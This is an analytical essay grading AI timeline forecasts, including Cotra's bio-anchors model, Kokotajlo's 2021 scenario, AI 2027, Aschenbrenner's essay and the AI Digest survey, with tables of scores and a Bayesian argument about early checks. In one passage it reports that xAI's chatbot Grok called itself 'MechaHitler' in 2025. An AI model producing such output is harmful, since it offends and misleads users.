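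Some prominent scientists were doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, the AI researcher John McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded.

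Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s. He might also have been persuaded by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 attack on the AI methods of the day he considers largely correct. But he admits he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next.

AI researchers have not promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists warned colleagues against promising too much.

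### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had found them by searching the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction was a range.

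Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 (39%) of the other 33. They also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the theory.

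Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) discovered the error and reported it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

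| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

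A cluster around 20 years isn't necessarily a mistake. If AI that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, the median date always stays the same distance away. Armstrong and Sotala were more worried that the 15 predictions that had already failed were spread over the same distances as the rest, which suggested that the newer ones might share their faults. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so they had no successful predictions to compare with either group, and nobody could tell whether a correct prediction would have looked different.

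The collection also contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from AI Impacts' edited version. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, together about 70% of the total. The people who assembled the collection had ties to some of the futurists, and people searching from another network might have found quite different predictions.

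### Kurzweil's score

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail: the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's argument that a program can't understand language, Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives an AI would have, and Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil's book offers the most predictions to check, because it describes the technology of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail.

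Volunteers organized by Armstrong graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and, later, those for 2019. They were much harsher than Kurzweil had been when he graded the first set himself.

A forecaster's score depends heavily on how the grader treats predictions that came partly true. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Good dictation software was on sale by then, but most people still typed. A generous grader would give him credit for the technology, while a strict one would mark the prediction false because of the word "most". Graders also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Scoring by the percentage correct gives an easy prediction, such as smaller computers, the same weight as a surprising one.

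Accurate predictions about gadgets would only weakly support Ray Kurzweil's dates for AI. He has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and that deadline has not yet passed.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate from measurable trends when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Grokking bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains how her model works.

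Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She measured it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and used the human brain as a guide. The computation that "trained" the brain can be counted in several ways, so she made several estimates and weighted each one.

| What Cotra compared the training with | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
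| A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same network, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network as powerful as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
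| None of these, because all are far too low | | 10% |

She then estimated how fast that computation would become affordable. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years.

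A rough calculation for the third row shows how this becomes a date. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the gap was a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. Taking two and a half years for algorithms, the yearly growth is

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (price) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5

Multiplying by 2.5 every year closes the gap in about 29 years, or around 2049. The full model, with all the rows and faster growth before 2025, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her earlier results as a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15% chance by 2036. When she released the draft, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

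In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened. He found that she was close on spending and the price of computation, but had left out the growing length of training runs, which added to the total computation used. Her worst error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency had roughly tripled each year.

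Together, these changes multiplied the effective computation behind the largest models by about 10.7 each year. At that rate, the gap in the rough calculation closes in 11 years, around 2031. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms gives about 2035.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match a program from 2012, which means the amount needed halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim directly at a goal nobody has reached. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction. She had written that she spent less time thinking about this part of the model than about the other three main parts.

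Algorithmic progress is still hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation required halves every six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Someone who updated Cotra's model today could make another large error in estimating algorithmic progress.

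Cotra's starting assumption, that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, was also uncertain. It rested partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a reader comment published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

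Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had largely decided the final date in advance. The commenter thinks that if Cotra had got the algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Her model's results were close to her overall view, which is consistent with this suspicion but also with her having trusted the model.

Alexander says that her date "no longer seems plausible", but 2050 is still 24 years away, and he is comparing her forecast with newer ones that may also be wrong. He cites Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, and says that it gives 2030 with corrected numbers. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 update of Davidson's model, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030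 came from a judgement that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the update describes as hard to ground in evidence.

### From past failure to present doubt

People understandably doubt today's dates for human-level AI, because brilliant people who knew the field well expected it within a few decades and were wrong. Conversable Economist suggests that experts can be so excited about advances that they underestimate the remaining difficulties. Armstrong and Sotala write that experts tend to predict well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks. Forecasters of human-level AI get no feedback on a predicted date until it passes.

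But the failures largely reflect one fact, counted many times. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date was wrong, however many people had made one, just as every prediction that powered flight would come earlier than it did was wrong.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a short record, shows how much this matters:

chance of success next time = (past successes + 1) / (past attempts + 2)

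If the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were independent attempts, the next one would have a 1 in 17 chance of coming true, or about 6%. If they all came from one shared mistake, they would count as a single failure, and the chance would be 1 in 3. Neither number is a sensible forecast of AI, but the difference shows why 15 failures can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

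People also remember the boldest predictions best. Scientists who expected nothing dramatic for a century had little reason to publish a date, and few magazines would have quoted them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts of ten years or more in many fields are often too vague to score, so the ones people do score may not be typical.

Modern forecasters have a fair claim to better methods than Simon's. He extrapolated from a few programs, while Cotra used trends that others could check within six years. Some earlier forecasters took a similar approach, though. Muehlhauser searched the collection and found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

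Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate languages because translation requires intuition. Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s, but he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Some readers probably drew a much stronger conclusion about AI than his argument supported.

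According to AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, AI progressed faster in writing text and code than the surveyed researchers had expected, and slower in playing games and in robotics. AI Impacts also shuffled the researchers' dates at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%. AI Impacts took the comparison with the real forecasts as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists was too early.

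Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. This is different from expecting AI later, because greater uncertainty also makes early dates more probable for someone whose median is far away. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecaster now expects. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized the model for using single values for rates such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a range of rates, she would have given more probability to the 2030s and to dates long after 2050.

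## Forecasts made since 2020 that can now be scored

Cotra's median date of 2050 is a long way off, but other forecasts from the 2020s covered only the next few years, and people have begun to grade them. Some forecasters wrote year-by-year narratives, while others gave numerical answers to set questions.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make each year the most plausible continuation of the one before, and he expected to get many details wrong.

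*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 claims from the first three years and grades each one.

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is the sum of the yearly figures. The published summary lists eight claims as partly right and six as wrong, which omits two of the 35. On the corrected count, 54% were right and 20% were wrong. The share that was right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is normal for a story in which each year builds on the last.

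The grader also rated how hard each claim had been to predict, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Each claim earned two points if right and one if partly right, and those points were multiplied by its difficulty. The average score was 3.37 with the difficulty ratings and 1.43 without them. The ratio of the two, about 2.4, is the typical difficulty of the claims that earned Kokotajlo his points. That lies between "expert consensus" (2) and "speculative but on trend" (3), so sensible extrapolation accounts for much of his success. But the grader rated difficulty in 2025, when it was hard to remember how strange some of these claims had sounded in 2021.

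A few of the correct claims were harder to get right. Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay back the cost of training within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The grader was also impressed by his claim that nobody would release substantially bigger models in 2024. The journalist Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo in 2026, counts that claim against him because companies did train some bigger models that year.

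The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Lifland had not checked all the scores carefully. The grader also had OpenAI's o3-mini model grade some of the claims, without web search. Its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also found two predictions that the human had missed, so the number of claims depends on the grader.

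Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, also went through the later years with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had correctly foreseen that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents that work on their own and check each other's output. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet until American liberals and conservatives use completely separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but considers it possible that AI propaganda is as widespread as he predicted and nobody outside the companies and bot farms can tell. That possibility is hard to test, but the split into separate technologies would have been obvious, and it did not happen.

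He also expected new chip factories too soon, and he thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He had imagined assistants that play video games with their users, but hadn't worked out how much processing the images would cost or how little revenue the assistants would bring in. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, but he says the number is already in the billions.

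People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario partly because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred people had written similar stories that year, the best of them would look impressive even if all hundred had been guessing. AI 2027 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo because he was already known for the earlier scenario when AI 2027 was published.

### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. For predictions with numbers, the group estimated a **pace multiplier**, the speed of actual events relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

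AI 2027, published in early April 2025, can be scored against OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion at the time. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

pace multiplier = time the story took / time reality took

In the story, this takes two to three months, depending on when in June the company gets there. It actually took about six months, so the multiplier (the actual pace divided by the predicted pace) is between a third and a half. The group's own figure was 44%.

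| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | | 104% or 66% |
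| How much AI speeds up AI research | | | About 17% |

The two results for coding tasks come from the same measurements. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. A critic could fairly use the published curve, because that was what readers saw, but the model's run is better evidence of whether the group understood the trend.

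The 17% for research speed is also misleading by itself. After AI 2027 came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project then concluded that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had thought. The 17% measures progress from the original, higher estimate, so it could be low even if AI's help had grown as fast as predicted. The AI Futures Project thinks the low grade is arguably unfair for this reason, though its estimate of the starting point was still wrong.

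Overall, the group estimated that progress was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the mean would have been 75% even if the other eight averaged only 53%. The group preferred the lower figure because it is less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of compute than how much compute companies will have. That is a good reason, but nobody had chosen the averaging method in advance.

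In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from removing old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the worst results. The group thought the early-2026 chapter on automated coding had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter did worse, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

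Company revenue has since passed another of AI 2027's forecasts, which was $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). The scenario's 2026 valuation of $2.5 trillion looks too high so far. In September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*.

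### When forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and it chose the measures and the method of averaging. Its percentages don't seem inflated, since it used the averaging method that gave the lower scores and graded itself harshly on research speed. Its judgement that most of the claims without numbers were on schedule is easier to dispute.

For example, it described AI's ability to help with bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out needing the higher level, and that helping a novice a little is very different from helping enough to make them dangerous. The scenario also said that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer behave as outrageously as some had in 2023 and 2024, unless users encouraged them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called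 itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behavior but not all of it, so the group did not decide whether the prediction was right.

The group also admitted that its description of how companies train models was an easy prediction because it was already true at the time of writing. It had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but found that the real lead was at most two months. When a reader pointed out that companies were also releasing their best models sooner than in the story, a member of the group agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it.

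Another reader, commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, noticed that the group could measure capabilities and revenue but had no comparable way to grade the scenario's claims about AI's goals. Accurate forecasts of capabilities and revenue are therefore weak evidence for those claims, which are the part of the scenario that frightens people.

The annual *State of AI Report* also grades its own predictions. Its latest success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much credit partly correct predictions get. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) advises readers to be suspicious of the partial grades and gives a reason for each.

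Outside graders aren't necessarily stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality only about a month behind the scenario and concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. But AI still hadn't reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench by the end of December. A month's delay is also large so early on, because taking six months to cover five months of the scenario means moving at about 83% of the predicted pace. The developer of an independent tracker, described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, has AI agents collect the evidence but approves every change of verdict himself, which is a sensible precaution given how o3-mini did on the earlier scenario.

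### "Situational Awareness"

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's main claims. It rates three as on track, those about AI's capabilities, how fast companies are scaling up, and how much they are spending. Two, including AGI by 2027, are still open. It marks as wrong his claim that models anyone can download would fall far behind, because Chinese companies have kept releasing good ones. Readers disagree about what this shows, since some of those companies train their models on the output of American ones and might fall behind if they lost that access.

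The scorecard is wrong that "expert medians" for AGI fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, because the 2033 date comes from Metaculus's public forecasters. AI researchers still put high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s in the two latest AI Impacts surveys.

Aschenbrenner also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The best estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion, so he was probably too optimistic. Most other forecasters had underestimated revenue.

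### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra came third among the respondents.

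Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
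| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

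The two starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while people were answering.

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents claimed. For revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. But all the respondents were forecasting the same few outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than hundreds of ranges for separate outcomes would be.

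Some of the close results are less impressive than they look. The FrontierMath median was almost perfect partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The OSWorld forecast looked fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but Epoch AI later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

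The error on SWE-bench may be partly due to faults in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only 84%, below the survey's 88% and AI 2027's 85%. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation because earlier analyses had found faults in only 5–10% of the problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up, so it is unclear how fast AI's real coding ability was improving.

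The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Respondents started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The median respondent expected the number of people naming technology as the country's biggest problem to grow about fivefold, but it barely rose. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses and worries about AI safety to get much more attention.

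The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. OpenAI raised it in three and dropped the fourth, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended.

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| AI acting autonomously | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |

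The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. On the weapons question, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent a new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked that AI could also reach the higher level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. The questions also required people to predict OpenAI's decisions, and a cautious company may raise a level before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

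Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the AI research benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time. Since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, this mostly compares people with short timelines to people with very short ones, and doesn't show how someone who expects AGI in 2080 would have done.

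A broader group of experts seems to have done worse. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared its expert panel's forecasts with recent benchmark results and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra chose five fields and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She checked these forecasts on August 13 for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

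| Field | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
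| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed gives less support for this. If AI's chance of completing each remaining task had stayed the same from month to month, her probabilities would imply an expected total of about three easier tasks and 0.6 harder ones by mid-August. AI had done three of the easier ones, if we include the story game, and one or none of the harder ones. The monthly chance probably rose during the year, which would mean fewer tasks expected by mid-August and make her forecasts look slightly too cautious,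 but ten tasks are too few to tell.

AI was most clearly ahead of her forecast in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. People who replied to her on X doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The manuscripts weaken that doubt, but her forecast depends on whether a top journal would accept one.

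Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over AI research. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

### The boldest short-term claims

In *2025 in AI predictions*, one of her yearly collections, the computer scientist Jessica Taylor graded 12 claims about 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and ten false or probably false.

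In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor grades as mostly false. Musk has since said that an AI smarter than any human at anything will "for sure" exist by the end of 2026. Another poster predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. A third expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model scored about 37%. The one correct claim came from Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would complete more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

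Nine of the ten failures overestimated AI. The exception was Taylor's own, a word puzzle that she had wrongly thought would still defeat AI.

Taylor warns that this is a biased sample, because people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect striking progress. If 1,000 people's expectations are spread evenly around the truth and only the 50 most optimistic people post theirs, nearly all 50 posts will turn out too optimistic, even though the 1,000 were right on average. The collection therefore shows that bold claims about the next year usually fail, but not that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic. The AI Digest survey, which asked everyone the same questions, found errors in both directions.

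Taylor also marks a forecast as false even if it included a probability. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on 40% of the forecasts they give a 60% chance.

Two of the predictions she collected for 2026 can already be graded. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, wrote that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, so he was right if succeeding half the time is enough. Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI Digest survey, thought it "very likely" that a data center of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational by then. In September the largest was running at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*,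 so he narrowly missed.

### Which questions forecasters got right

| Kind of question | Results | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Survey medians close on three of five, too low on Cybench and OSWorld | Flawed tests, and scores that graders later corrected |
| Revenue | Survey far too low, AI 2027 slightly too low, Aschenbrenner probably too high | Most of the growth came from two companies |
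| Adoption | Kokotajlo too low on chatbot users; the claim about Manus and office jobs far too high | Few forecasts gave a number |
| Risk levels | Survey expected two of three rises | The company sets its own levels |
| Politics and public opinion | Too much propaganda, public concern and Chinese state control | Often a matter of judgement, or of one poll question |
| Factories and data centers | Chip factories late, gigawatt data center slightly late | Only two examples |

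Forecasters did best on benchmarks and worse on how people and institutions would respond to AI. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate for effects outside the laboratory. That may explain the errors about public concern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the survey's largest error was on revenue, which had a clear trend.

These records are also less independent than they look. Lifland helped write AI 2027, commented on the grading of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario and advised on Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. The survey and AI 2027 both underestimated revenue in the same year, so their errors count as a single surprise.

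Nearly all these forecasters expected AI to advance quickly. Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", and Collier, who calls herself one, agreed that moderates don't have a good record. Kokotajlo and Collier may be right, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is some evidence that they are. But few moderates have published a detailed account of the next five years, so most of them can't be graded claim by claim, as Kokotajlo has been.

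## Why an early check says little about a distant forecast

The forecasts from the 2020s that people have graded mostly covered the next few years. A typical AGI forecast puts most of its probability on later dates, and most predictions of catastrophe put nearly all of it there. Some people already say that the pessimists were wrong because no disaster has happened, while others say that they were right because AI has improved so quickly. Both judgements are early checks, made well before the dates on which the forecast puts most of its probability.

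The case against relying on such a check is short:

1. An observation favors one forecast over another only by the likelihood ratio between them.
2. A distant forecast gives the event little chance of happening before an early check.
3. So if two forecasts are both distant, both made it very likely that nothing would have happened by the check, and the event's absence hardly favors either of them.

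Someone who rejects this conclusion can show that one of the forecasts wasn't distant, because it gave the event a good chance of happening before the check. Or they can use evidence other than the event's absence, such as an early sign that only one of the forecasts had led people to expect.

For the absence of an event, the likelihood ratio between forecasts A and B is

(1 − a) / (1 − b)

where a and b are the chances they gave to the event happening before the check. If neither chance was above 10%, the ratio must lie between 0.9 and about 1.11, however much the forecasts differ about later years. One forecaster could be certain that the event will happen in 2040 and another certain that it never will, and its absence in 2026 would not favor either of them.

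### Two forecasts of a date

Suppose one forecaster's median for some AI capability is five years away and another's is 35 years away. Both assume a constant hazard rate, about 12.9% a year for the shorter forecast and 2% a year for the longer one. The last column is for an observer who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely.

| Years without the event | Chance of this on the shorter forecast | Chance of this on the longer forecast | Multiplier for the odds on the shorter forecast | Observer's confidence in the shorter forecast |
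|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98% | 0.89 | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% | 0.70 | 41% |
| 5 | 50% | 91% | 0.55 | 36% |
| 10 | 25% | 82% | 0.30 | 23% |

One year without the predicted event barely changes the observer's confidence in either forecast, even though their medians are 30 years apart. Ten such years are substantial evidence against the shorter forecast, but an observer who started out 90% confident in it would still be about 73% confident.

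How quickly this evidence builds up depends on how a forecast spreads probability over the years, as well as on its median. Suppose the first forecaster rules out the next two years and thinks the event equally likely at any time in the six years after that, which keeps the median at five years. One year without the event now slightly favors this forecast, by a ratio of 1.02, because the longer forecast gave the event a 2% chance of happening in that year. After five years without the event, the multiplier is 0.55, the same as before. After eight, this forecast is ruled out, whereas a forecast with the same median but a constant hazard rate would have given a one-in-three chance of no event by then.

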